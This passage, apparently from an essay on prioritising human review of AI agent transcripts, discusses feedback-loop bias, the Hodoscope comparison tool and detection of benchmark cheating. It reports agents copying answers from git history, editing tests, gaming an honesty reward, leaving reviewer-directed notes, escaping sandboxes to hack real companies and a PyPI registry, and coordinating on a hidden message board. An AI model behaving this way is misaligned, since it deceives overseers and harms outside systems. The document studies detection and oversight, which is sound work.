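If the two rates are equal, this simplifies to p. New finds then reproduce the current division of attention, however uneven, and the reviewer never learns that the groups are alike. The division settles at a level that depends on chance in the early reviews. If we start with one ball of each kind, every final division is equally likely, so there is a 40% chance that one group ends up with more than 80% of the reviews.

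With rates of 10% and 11%, A's share of new finds is always slightly below its current share of attention. When A gets 50% of the attention, it accounts for 47.6% of new finds, and when it gets 30%, it accounts for 28.0%. A's share of attention therefore keeps falling, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it approaches zero. If attention matched the true rates, A would get 47.6%.

The proof describes the long run, which can take years to reach. Starting from ten balls of each kind, the average drift would raise B's share to only about 61% after 24,000 reviews, or nine years at 50 a week. Over a shorter period, early luck matters more than the difference in rates.

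Ranking systems can go wrong much faster, because they usually take the top of the list instead of drawing at random. Suppose the reviewer always opens a transcript from the group with more past finds, and tosses a coin while the groups are tied. After the first find, every later review goes to the group it came from. There is a 48% chance that this is A, the group with the lower failure rate.

Forgetting old finds can also speed up the drift. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. A fair division would have sent 57% of patrols to the first district. When each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, the simulation eventually sent all patrols there. The records were already a poor guide to drug use, since the first district had 87 times as many recorded incidents as another, randomly chosen district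 but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use.

### Discounting finds from heavily searched groups

The correction gives a find less weight if people were already looking in the group where it was found. After each find, the reviewer draws a second ball and adds a ball for the find only if the second ball has the other letter. The chance of adding an A ball becomes pλ_A(1 − p), and the chance of adding a B ball becomes (1 − p)λ_B p. Both contain the factor p(1 − p), so new balls arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, and the urn settles at the true proportions.

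For example, suppose that both groups have a failure rate of 10%, and that 900 of 1,000 reviews go to A and 100 to B. The reviewer finds 90 failures in A and ten in B. The correction keeps 10% of the failures from A and 90% of those from B, which leaves nine from each. A less wasteful version keeps every failure and divides each group's count by its share of reviews, which gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 10/0.1 = 100 for B. Either way, the reviewer still deals with all 100 failures, because the correction affects only where to look next.

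In simulations with PredPol, a commercial policing program, Ensign and colleagues applied the correction by filtering the program's input data. The program's predictions were still noisy, but they then varied around the right proportions.

The correction relies on several assumptions:

- Every group has some chance of a review, and the reviewer knows that chance. A fixed cutoff at the top of a ranking breaks this assumption.
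- The reviewer finds failures at the true rate in every group. If both groups have the same failure rate but people recognize 90% of the failures in A and 30% of those in B, the corrected urn settles at 75% for A. Reviewers' errors of this kind need a separate remedy.
- Someone has already divided the items into groups, and the only thing to learn is each group's failure rate.

The last assumption is the one that most limits finding novel failures. The correction can keep a neglected group of transcripts from going unreviewed, but it doesn't favor unfamiliar failures within a group. It is also meant to match review effort to failure rates, so a group with very rare but serious failures would still get few reviews.

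### When nobody complains

Police also learn about crimes from residents, and fraud teams learn about fraud from cardholders. These reports don't depend on where investigators looked, so they counteract the drift. The table shows where A's share of attention settles when Ensign and colleagues' formula is applied to the same two groups, assuming that complaints reflect the true rates of 10% and 11%.

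| Weight given to complaints | A's long-run share of attention |
|---|---|
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 5% | 29.0% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| None | 0% |

When complaints and reviewers' finds have equal weight, A's share is very close to the 47.6% that matches the true rates. Giving complaints a weight of only 5% still keeps A from disappearing. The effect is weaker when the groups differ more, and real complaints are often skewed, as the paper acknowledges. Still, an independent source of reports makes a large difference.

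The most important difference between card fraud and agent logs is that some agent failures may never draw a complaint. A fraud victim loses money and has a reason to complain, and the owner of a server damaged by an agent may also notice. But if an agent quietly weakens a test, or reports a check that it never ran, there may be nobody who knows enough to complain. Even when an agent's actions affect outsiders, the report can come late, as with the Anthropic test run that went undetected for about three months. If a team treated every transcript without a complaint as harmless, as fraud systems eventually do with undisputed payments, it would train its software to treat such failures as normal.

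### Random checks as a substitute

Random checks can provide some of the independent evidence that complaints provide in card fraud. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) studies this for insurance claims. In its simulation, each claim has two features between 0 and 1, and the log-odds of fraud are θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, with both weights equal to 1. The insurer doesn't know the weights and updates its estimates after each investigation.

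When the insurer always investigated the claim with the highest predicted risk, it chose a claim with x = (1, 1) every time. From such claims it could learn only the sum θ₁ + θ₂. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 fit them as well as the true weights did, and the estimates were still wrong after 1,000 investigations. When the insurer chose claims at random, with probabilities proportional to their predicted risk, the estimates converged on the true weights.

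This is good evidence that always opening the top item can stop a model from learning, however many labels it gets. It is weaker evidence for the remedy. Revelas and colleagues have not proved that their rule always works, and in the simulation the model already had the right formula and only needed to learn the weights. A novel failure may depend on something the model's formula leaves out.

The rule would also behave differently in a huge collection. Suppose 50 transcripts have a predicted risk of 50% and 100,000 have a predicted risk of 0.1%. The risks add up to 25 in the first group and 100 in the second, so 80% of the reviews would go to transcripts that look harmless. That may be too much exploration for a team with 50 reviews a week.

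In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) considers how much random checking a company needs before it can let software approve payments unsupervised. Deng proves that the labels already available can't establish the current error rate without an assumption about how it changes over time. Recent payments whose labels haven't arrived yet could all be fraudulent or all genuine, and the existing data would look the same.

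If the rate stays constant, the number of random checks without a single failure that a team needs is

n = ln δ / ln(1 − r)

rounded up, where r is the highest acceptable rate and δ is the accepted chance of a wrong conclusion. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of unflagged transcripts contain a failure, a team would need 2,995 clean checks, or about 60 weeks at 50 a week. Deng also subtracts an allowance from r for change since the checks took place. If that allowance uses up half the limit, the requirement doubles to 5,990. A company that replaced its agent models every few months could hardly collect that much evidence before it went out of date.

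Doing more random audits can reduce the total number of payments people review. In one of Deng's tests on past payment data, people reviewed 27.0% of payments when the random audit rate was 5% and 23.2% when it was 10%, because the extra evidence let the software approve more payments by itself. At an audit rate of 30%, the audits took more time than they saved, and people reviewed 37.6%. These figures depend on correct labels eventually arriving. For agent transcripts, the random audits would have to supply those labels too.

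## Hodoscope: comparing groups of agent actions without labels

Random audits take a lot of reviewing time when failures are rare. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) present a tool that offers a better way to choose what to read in agent transcripts before anyone has labeled them. They tested it on logs from coding benchmarks, so their results are more direct evidence about agents than results from astronomy or fraud detection.

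Hodoscope highlights actions that are more common in one group of transcripts than in others, whether or not they are rare overall. It relies on the observation that misbehavior is rarely spread evenly across groups. For example, if one model has learned to exploit a loophole in a test and others haven't, its transcripts contain actions that theirs lack. In Pelleg and Moore's artificial example, none of the points in the small circle looked unusual because they were packed so closely together. Comparing that data with a second set that contained only the X would have revealed the circle.

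### How the comparison works

1. Split each transcript into actions, meaning single tool calls and their results. A language model summarizes each action in two lines, one for what the agent did and one for why.
2. Turn each summary into an embedding, which has 3,072 numbers by default.
3. Place the embeddings on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together.
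4. For each group of transcripts, estimate how densely its actions fill each part of the map.
5. Subtract the average density of the other groups.
6. Show a reviewer the map, with the group's overrepresented regions in red, or a ranked list of its actions.

The summaries leave out the details of the task. If an agent prints lines 360 to 380 of a file in Django, a framework for building websites, the summary should include only that it read some lines of a source file to inspect the surrounding logic. The same action in another program should get almost the same summary. The researchers adjusted the instructions for the summaries using 19 examples of ordinary coding actions, none of which involved cheating.

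For step 4, the software puts a small bell-shaped bump on every action and averages the bumps within each group. The density difference for group g at a point p on the map is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1/(K − 1)) Σ f_g′(p)

where f_g is the density of group g, K is the number of groups and the sum runs over all the other groups. If group g has a density of 0.09 at some point and two other groups have 0.01 and 0.03, the difference is 0.09 − 0.02 = 0.07.

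Because the formula averages the other groups, a trick can stand out even if more than one group uses it. Suppose two models out of 15 have a density of 0.09 at a point and the other 13 have a density of zero there. The difference for each of the two is 0.09 − 0.09/14, or about 0.084, so the trick is almost as visible as if only one model used it. If all 15 use it equally often, the difference is zero.

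The ranked list starts with the action that has the largest density difference. After that, each new entry is the action i with the highest value of

score(i) = w(Δ_g(x_i)) · min ‖x_i − x_j‖

where x_i is the action's position on the map and the minimum is its distance to the nearest action already on the list. The function w converts density differences into weights. Positive differences get a weight between 0.1 and 1, and negative ones a weight between 0 and 0.1.

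Suppose the list has one entry so far. Action A is 0.1 away from it and has a weight of 1, so it scores 0.1. Action B is 2 away, in a moderately distinctive region with a weight of 0.5, so it scores 1. Action C is 3 away, in a region where the groups barely differ, with a weight of 0.1, so it scores 0.3. B has the highest score and comes next. Scoring this way moves the list from one distinctive region to another instead of showing 20 examples of the same thing, though it occasionally includes an ordinary action. The researchers prefer the interactive map for human reviewers, according to the *Hodoscope* page on PyPI, the site that distributes the software.

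### A loophole in Commit0

Commit0 is a benchmark that removes most of the code from a real software project and asks an agent to write it again. When the researchers compared 15 models on it, they noticed a cluster of actions that was unusually common for MiniMax-M2.5. These were commands to git, the software that records the earlier versions of a project. The benchmark had removed the code from the current version but not from the history, so an agent could find the original code there and copy it.

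Nobody had reported this loophole before. The researchers told OpenHands, an organization that ranks coding agents partly by their Commit0 scores. *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) describes the fix, which was to give agents a copy of the project without its history. OpenHands then reran the affected models.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Running time before | Running time after |
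|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so the benchmark probably had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight solved tasks to three, and each of the other models lost two. The evidence against MiniMax-M2.5 is strong, because it also took almost four times as long once it had to write the code itself. The other models' losses could be partly due to chance, and DeepSeek's model was faster after the fix.

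People found a way of cheating that no rule described, in logs that were already public, and a change to the benchmark confirmed it. The benchmarks for feedback loops don't measure this kind of discovery. Zhong and colleagues report that each of their investigations took less than ten minutes of human review and required inspecting at most 12 actions.

### Two known exploits and the rank to first hit

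The other two tests checked whether the tool would help people find cheating that was already documented. ImpossibleBench gives agents coding tasks that they can't solve honestly, so any agent that passes has cheated. The researchers compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the original, solvable versions. The map showed separate clusters for editing the tests, adding special cases to the code and keeping hidden variables to satisfy a test.

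The third test used SWE-bench, in which agents fix real software bugs. An early evaluation of the model iQuest-Coder-V1 had used outdated copies of the projects, whose git history contained the later fixes. The researchers compared its actions with those of four other models. Only 79 of iQuest's 4,006 actions ran the command that lists past versions, but they formed a visible cluster.

To measure reviewing effort, the researchers wrote strict rules that identify clear cases of cheating, such as editing a test file. They then counted how far down the ranked list the first such action appeared. The figures are averages over ten runs, each using a random half of the data.

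| Test | Actions in the target group | Share that were clear cheating | Rank to first hit, Hodoscope | Rank to first hit, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 940 | 17.3% | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 26,375 | 1.1% | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 4,006 | 3.3% | 3 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the rank to first hit by a factor of 6 to 23, but cheating was common in all three groups. Judging by the paper's figures on text length, a reviewer reading random actions would also have reached the first hit quickly, after less than half the text of one average transcript on Commit0 and SWE-bench, and between two and three transcripts on ImpossibleBench. These tests don't show how Hodoscope would perform for a company looking for a failure in one transcript per million, which is a much harder problem.

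The ranks also leave out part of the reviewer's work, because they count positions within the target group, as if the reviewer already knew which group to look at. With 15 models on Commit0, a reviewer would have had to look through several maps or lists first.

The ranks also depend on the reviewer recognizing cheating on sight, because hits were identified by a rule. The first 20 actions on the list contained on average only 1.2 hits for ImpossibleBench and 1.3 for SWE-bench, so a reviewer who used only the list would often have to notice the problem from a single example. The map makes the problem easier to notice by showing many similar actions close together.

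The ImpossibleBench result is also less independent than the others, because Zhong and Raghunathan helped create that benchmark and knew what cheating on it looked like.

### Which parts of the method mattered

The researchers removed or replaced one part of the method at a time. The table gives the average rank to first hit.

| Version | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
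| No comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| No density weights, only distance on the map | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| No summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Cheaper models for summaries and embeddings | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN, a standard clustering method | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Removing the summaries hurt results most on SWE-bench, where the rank worsened from 3 to 31, no better than random order. The loss on the other two tests was small. The raw text of a SWE-bench action is full of file names and other words from the project, so its embedding probably places actions from the same project together, whatever the agent was doing. As with light curves, the algorithm's success on SWE-bench depended on the choice of features.

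Comparing groups, the tool's central idea, clearly helped only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two tests, listing actions from the densest parts of the target group's own map worked almost as well, because the cheating there consisted of many nearly identical commands, which form a dense cluster on that map.

Spreading the list across the map with no density weights did worse than random order on average in all three tests. The points farthest from everything already seen are probably mostly uninteresting outliers, like the astronomers' artefacts. HDBSCAN also did worse than the full method, even though the researchers used the correct answers to choose its settings.

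The cheaper models, both released in 2024, did about as well as the newer ones. The software has to summarize every action, so the price of the model matters. With the default models, the SWE-bench test cost about $35 for 11,855 actions, or 0.3 cents each. If Anthropic's 50 to 100 million weekly transcripts averaged 50 actions each, summarizing them all at that price would cost $7 million to $15 million a week. Using cheaper models or a random sample would reduce the bill, but a sample would leave out most of the rarest failures.

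### Why a model judge called the exploit routine

The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether anything was suspicious about one of the actions in which iQuest's agent read the git history. The model called it "a routine investigation step," but identified the problem immediately when they added a description of the known exploit.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that the exploit may not have been widely documented in the model's training data. A simpler explanation is that reading a project's history is usually routine. It was cheating here because the task was a test and the history contained the answer, but you can't tell either from the command alone. A person who saw only that command might well have agreed with the judge. The map showed the human reviewers that one model ran such commands far more often than the others, which the judge had no way to see.

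This was one action shown to one judge, and other evidence suggests that a less specific hint can be enough. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) told models to look for any sign that an agent had access to the correct answer. Their definition mentions leaked answers, solution files and hidden tests, but not version history. The models still found agents on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark, reading the official fix in the git history. They also found CORE-Bench tasks whose answers were in the plotting code, a flaw that apparently nobody had reported before.

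A supervised monitor with broad instructions can therefore find loopholes that its designers didn't anticipate, but it misses many. For this kind of flaw, GPT-5.4 caught an estimated 70% of the transcripts that people judged to be clear violations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42%.

Model judges have also often accepted sophisticated excuses from agents that cheated, according to the tool's announcement, *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* (2026). For this reason, the tool leaves the final decision to a person.

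### Giving the discoveries to a monitor

Once people have found a new kind of cheating, they can describe it to a monitor. The researchers tested this on ImpossibleBench. The monitor's instructions already told it to look for cheating and said that modifying tests was never acceptable. The researchers then added six examples from the Hodoscope map, with comments on why each was cheating. In the table, the ranking figures are the chance that the monitor rates a random cheating run as more suspicious than a random honest one. The detection figures are the share of cheating runs it catches when it wrongly flags 5% of honest ones.

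| Monitor | Ranking, without and with examples | Detection, without and with examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.9% → 68.4% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.9% → 71.2% | 36.3% → 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 90.5% → 90.7% | 70.6% → 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.7% → 92.6% | 86.0% → 58.0% |

The examples helped the two weaker models rank runs, though GPT-4o-mini still caught nothing at the 5% limit. They made the strongest model much worse. The paper suggests that a strong model could already recognize these patterns, and that the examples made it focus on them at the expense of its broader reasoning.

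The examples may also have made the strong model too suspicious. One of them treats a broader check for mock objects, which programmers use as stand-ins during testing, as a sign of cheating, but an honest fix could look similar. If honest runs received higher scores, the monitor would need a higher threshold to keep false alarms at 5%, and it would catch less cheating. The experiment didn't vary the number or choice of examples, so it can't show whether this happened. Adding a new discovery to a monitor's instructions could make it miss cheating that it used to catch, so a team should test the updated monitor on labeled transcripts before relying on it.

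### What the comparison misses

Hodoscope works best with at least two groups that differ in a useful way. It can group transcripts by model, score, task or any other recorded property, but someone has to choose which one to use. If a company compared a new model with the previous one and both had learned the same trick in training, the comparison would not reveal it, because a failure that is equally common in every group gives a density difference of zero.

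Hodoscope also has trouble with failures that happen only once, which may be the most serious ones. One bad action among 26,375 adds almost nothing to the density of its region, so it doesn't form a visible cluster. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

Hodoscope probably misses other failures because it focuses on single actions. An agent could do damage through a series of steps that each look ordinary. If an agent reports a check it never ran, there is no action to put on the map. A reviewer might still notice that a model runs such checks less often than others, because the map marks underrepresented regions in blue. The ranked list wouldn't help, since it gives those regions very low weights.

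The summaries can also hide harmful actions. They omit details by design, so a harmless change to a test and a harmful one may get almost the same description. The model that writes the summary also has to guess the agent's motive, and it could accept an excuse, as a monitor might.

Finally, the tool doesn't learn from the reviewer. The order of the list depends only on the map, so a reviewer who rejects ten harmless differences in debugging style gets the same eleventh item as one who confirms ten cases of cheating. The advantage is that one striking find can't fill the rest of the list with near copies, the way mergers filled the list of unusual galaxies. But the reviewer also can't push a whole family of harmless differences down the list. Adding interest labels to the same map could fix this, although no one has published a test of it.

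### Tools that start from a question

Most other tools for reading transcripts in bulk, such as Docent from the research lab Transluce, require the reviewer to specify what to look for. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a process in which a query selects transcripts and a language model then answers a question about each one, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. A further step can group the answers by cause. Transluce recommends that people who don't know exactly what they want start with a general description, such as "cases of cheating", and refine it after seeing the first results.

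Docent can also compare two models on the same tasks, by asking a language model to describe the differences. Transluce warns that a model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to report a difference even when there isn't a real one, and recommends such comparisons only for proposing hypotheses. Hodoscope's comparison is easier to check because it is based on how often each group takes each kind of action. People can label transcripts in Docent too. The documentation suggests using the labels to measure how well the model's judgments match people's, or to keep track of interesting runs, but not to rerank the other transcripts.

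Inspect Scout, which Mohl and colleagues used, works in a similar way. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes it as a tool for running "scanners" over thousands of transcripts in parallel. Each scanner looks for one named thing, such as a refusal or a sign that the agent knows it is being tested. Meerkat, a tool by Stein, Brown and colleagues, combines clustering with a searching agent to find violations that only become visible across several transcripts, but it still needs a description of the violation.

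One advantage of starting from a question is that it can produce a rate. For example, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of the coding sessions it examined. Hodoscope can't provide such a figure because it shows where groups differ but doesn't count how often a behavior occurs.

Two other systems, Clio and AutoLibra, fall between these approaches. Clio, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, summarizes and clusters conversations to show what people use Claude for. Nobody has to give it a question about misbehavior, but its clusters describe usage, so a rare failure could easily be missed in a large cluster of ordinary coding requests. AutoLibra starts from people's written comments on agent runs. According to Zhong and colleagues, it groups the behaviors mentioned in the comments and turns them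 into measures for scoring other runs. A written comment carries more information than a yes-or-no verdict. Writing one could spare reviewers the frustration that Pelleg and Moore's users felt when they couldn't explain a label, but someone still has to notice a behavior before commenting on it.

### What broad categories hide

Teams often sort failures into a short list of types, which can seem complete. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to classify failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong, which is a reason to doubt that complaints would reveal most agent failures. Seven named types covered more than 99% of these invisible failures, and only ten conversations were categorized as unexplained. The list may leave little out, or its categories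 may be broad enough to fit almost any failure.

Evidence from agents supports the second possibility. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, built new tasks from existing benchmarks, ran 22 combinations of models and agent software on them, and had a language model explain each failure. They then grouped the failures by cause. An embedding of each explanation supplied a measure of similarity, and a language model decided the unclear cases. To stop chains of loosely related failures from merging, the method requires

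d_in(K) − d_out(K) ≥ μ

for every group K with more than one member. Here d_in is the average similarity between members, d_out is the highest similarity between any member and any failure outside the group, and μ is a margin that the user sets.

The researchers compared these groups with eight fixed categories applied to the same 961 failures. The largest category, "incomplete," contained 264 failures, which spanned 163 of the finer groups. In one group, agents kept planning a necessary tool call but never made it. In another, they kept researching until the run ended and never created the file they were supposed to deliver. These failures have different causes and need different fixes.

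The number 163 depends on how finely the method divides the failures, though. The 163 groups contain an average of at most 1.6 "incomplete" failures each, so many contain only one. With a margin of 0.05, the method divided the 961 failures into 505 groups. Without the margin rule, it produced 23, and one of those contained 650 failures. The descriptions of these larger groups matched new failures 78% of the time, compared with 92% with the rule. In a small check, two people accepted 90% of the descriptions the method assigned and rejected 83% of similar but incorrect ones.

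The explanations behind the groups are also uncertain. The researchers tested 119 of them by building new tasks that should trigger the same error. The error recurred in at least two thirds of the new tasks for 20 explanations, and never recurred for 48. Some of the finer groups may therefore reflect a language model's account of a single run more than an error the agent tends to repeat.

Even so, the result matters for any feedback loop that uses named classes to steer reviewers away from familiar failures. If a reviewer marks a run as "incomplete" and the software classifies all such failures as familiar, it will move all 264 down the list, including any whose cause nobody has seen before.

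## How the agent failures of 2025 and 2026 were found

Researchers found the Commit0 loophole by comparing groups of transcripts without knowing what they would see. Most of the serious agent failures disclosed in 2026 were found in other ways, including searches for a known problem, a security alert and a broad search of another website's public records.

Any such search can fail in four ways. The records may be missing or unreliable. They may exist but not be covered by any monitor or search. A search may cover a transcript but rank it too low for anyone to open. Or someone may see the evidence without realizing that it matters. Learning from interest labels directly addresses only the ranking problem, so its value depends partly on how often ranking fails.

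### Anthropic's searches

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026).

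The company identified 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access, and used AI agents to search them. By the next day it had found three intrusions into real systems. All three happened in exercises where Claude had to break into a practice target and retrieve hidden text. An outside partner had built the exercises, and a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

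- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

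The intrusions took place in six runs, four of which attacked the same company. A reviewer opening the 141,006 runs in random order would have to open about 20,000 to reach the first of the six, which would take almost eight years at 50 runs a week. Anthropic needed a day because it knew from OpenAI's disclosure what to look for. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything, so Anthropic couldn't have relied on their complaints to find the intrusions.

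The search was fast, but Anthropic later reported that it had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The transcripts showed a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It happened in January, three months before the earliest of the others, and went undetected for about seven months. It apparently wasn't among the 141,006 runs, so a better ranking of them wouldn't have revealed it.

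Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, as well as training runs, subagent logs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity.

| Search | Transcripts | How Anthropic narrowed them | Intrusions found | What the search left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 | AI agents looked for internet access | 3 | A set of test runs that also had access |
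| August | The missed set | A scan of the whole set | 1 more | Transcripts from outside the cybersecurity tests |
| Wider scan | 481 million | A first stage looked for public network and web addresses and passed on 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed | The same 4, and nothing similar or worse | Failures with no sign of internet access |

The scan found the same four intrusions again, which was a useful check, although its designers already knew what those four looked like. The first stage dropped 98% of the transcripts, probably including any in which an agent had quietly weakened a test inside a sealed environment. The scan is therefore good evidence that these logs hold no other intrusions of the same kind, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of failure.

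Routine monitoring missed the intrusions because it mostly didn't cover them. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Full coverage might not have been enough either. When Anthropic tried newer monitors on the old transcripts, it found that a model's stated reasoning can mislead an automated monitor.

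### How Anthropic's reading changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, and in their written reasoning they mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. By the end of August, Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: the models had reasoned in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they had been willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

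The later assessment tested these explanations by changing the evidence the models saw and restarting them from chosen points in the transcripts. When the evidence made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The researchers also showed individual tool results from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to read those results as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased toward continuing, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from their statements alone.

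The research model that had stopped by itself usually continued the attack when researchers restarted it from points in its transcript, so the original stop may have been luck. In July, Anthropic had treated that stop as a tentative sign that more advanced models respond better. Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

Anthropic found no single cause of the behavior in the models' training, and evidence from their internal activity was weak. The company regards the behavior as a more severe form of problems it had already described, not as a new kind of misalignment. But none of its earlier tests had included both mixed signs about whether the environment was real or simulated and a task with no permitted solution.

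The July interpretation matters for feedback loops because an "operational failure" is close to what astronomers call an artefact. Nobody at Anthropic would have marked an attack on a real company as uninteresting, but a reviewer could easily have rejected a milder run from the same misconfigured exercise as a configuration fault. A feedback loop would then have ranked similar runs lower. Showing that the July interpretation was incomplete took weeks of experiments, which a reviewer with a few minutes per transcript can't run.

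### Oddities in training and in chat traffic

In February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic attributes the habit to other training tasks whose prompts did include one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company discarded three days of training, returned to a version from before the model learned the behavior, and changed the tasks.

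Of all these cases, this one is closest to the kind of failure a feedback loop is meant to find. A note to a nonexistent reader does no harm, so a monitor that looks for dangerous actions wouldn't flag it. Somebody had to find it strange and then work out that the model was writing for whoever might grade it. Anthropic doesn't say whether a person or an automated tool found the first note, or how many transcripts contained one.

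If thousands of runs contained such notes, an anomaly score would probably have missed them. Comparing successive versions of the model with Hodoscope might have worked better.

OpenAI's "calculator hacking" may be another example, but *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* doesn't report how anyone first noticed it. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. This was the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, who wrote the paper, knew of in ChatGPT traffic from the GPT-5 series.

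Their paper shows that an automated audit would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release. The audit takes real conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Software then checks the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior. The researchers ran this audit on GPT-5.1 retrospectively, and they call the result limited evidence because it rests on one relatively common behavior.

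In a later forecast, for GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2. The researchers had expected to detect new behaviors only at rates of about 3 in 100,000 or higher, so the audit might have missed calculator hacking if it had first appeared in GPT-5.4. An even rarer failure, occurring once in ten million conversations, has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

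OpenAI has also tried ranking conversations by how users react. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method in which language models look for conversations where the user's mood worsens, then judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain it. The models do this without a list of failures to look for. In one case, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, and the mistake became clear only after the user reported losing all their data.

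OpenAI's models were about twice as likely to break its rules in conversations where the user's mood worsened. Reviewing those conversations first would roughly halve the rank to first hit, a modest gain compared with Hodoscope's on coding benchmarks. The signal also isn't available in agent tests or training runs, which usually have no user.

### The agents' message board

OpenAI staff saw part of the Hugging Face problem almost two months before the company understood it. The incident began in Artifactory, a service that let the agents install software packages. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they could all write to Artifactory and so leave each other messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to May 12, when an agent in training asked other agents for a missing file. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using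 Artifactory as a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission.

On July 4, heavy agent activity caused Artifactory to fail. The security team investigated, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which erased the message board. The people leading that response didn't know the board existed or how important the agents' communication was. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests, and by July 8 agents had set up a new board.

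Within days, agents were attacking Hugging Face, which publicly reported an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own security software flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials on July 19. OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

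Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the second message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between July 8 and 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the software scored their test, not to steal the answers.

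How OpenAI selected transcripts strongly affected what the investigators could see. It first gave them about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. After the investigators pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI ran a simple search for the text that identified the board's location, which returned 1,196 transcripts. The two sets overlapped and totaled about 1,300 transcripts, of which the first set contained only about a fifth. Searching for the attack was a poor way to find the communication that made it possible, partly because some 500 agents used the board without joining the attack.

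The investigators also estimated how much was still missing from their data. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Many of the transcripts had gaps, so the data contained a little over 90% of that activity. Any team with two independent records of the same events could run a similar check.

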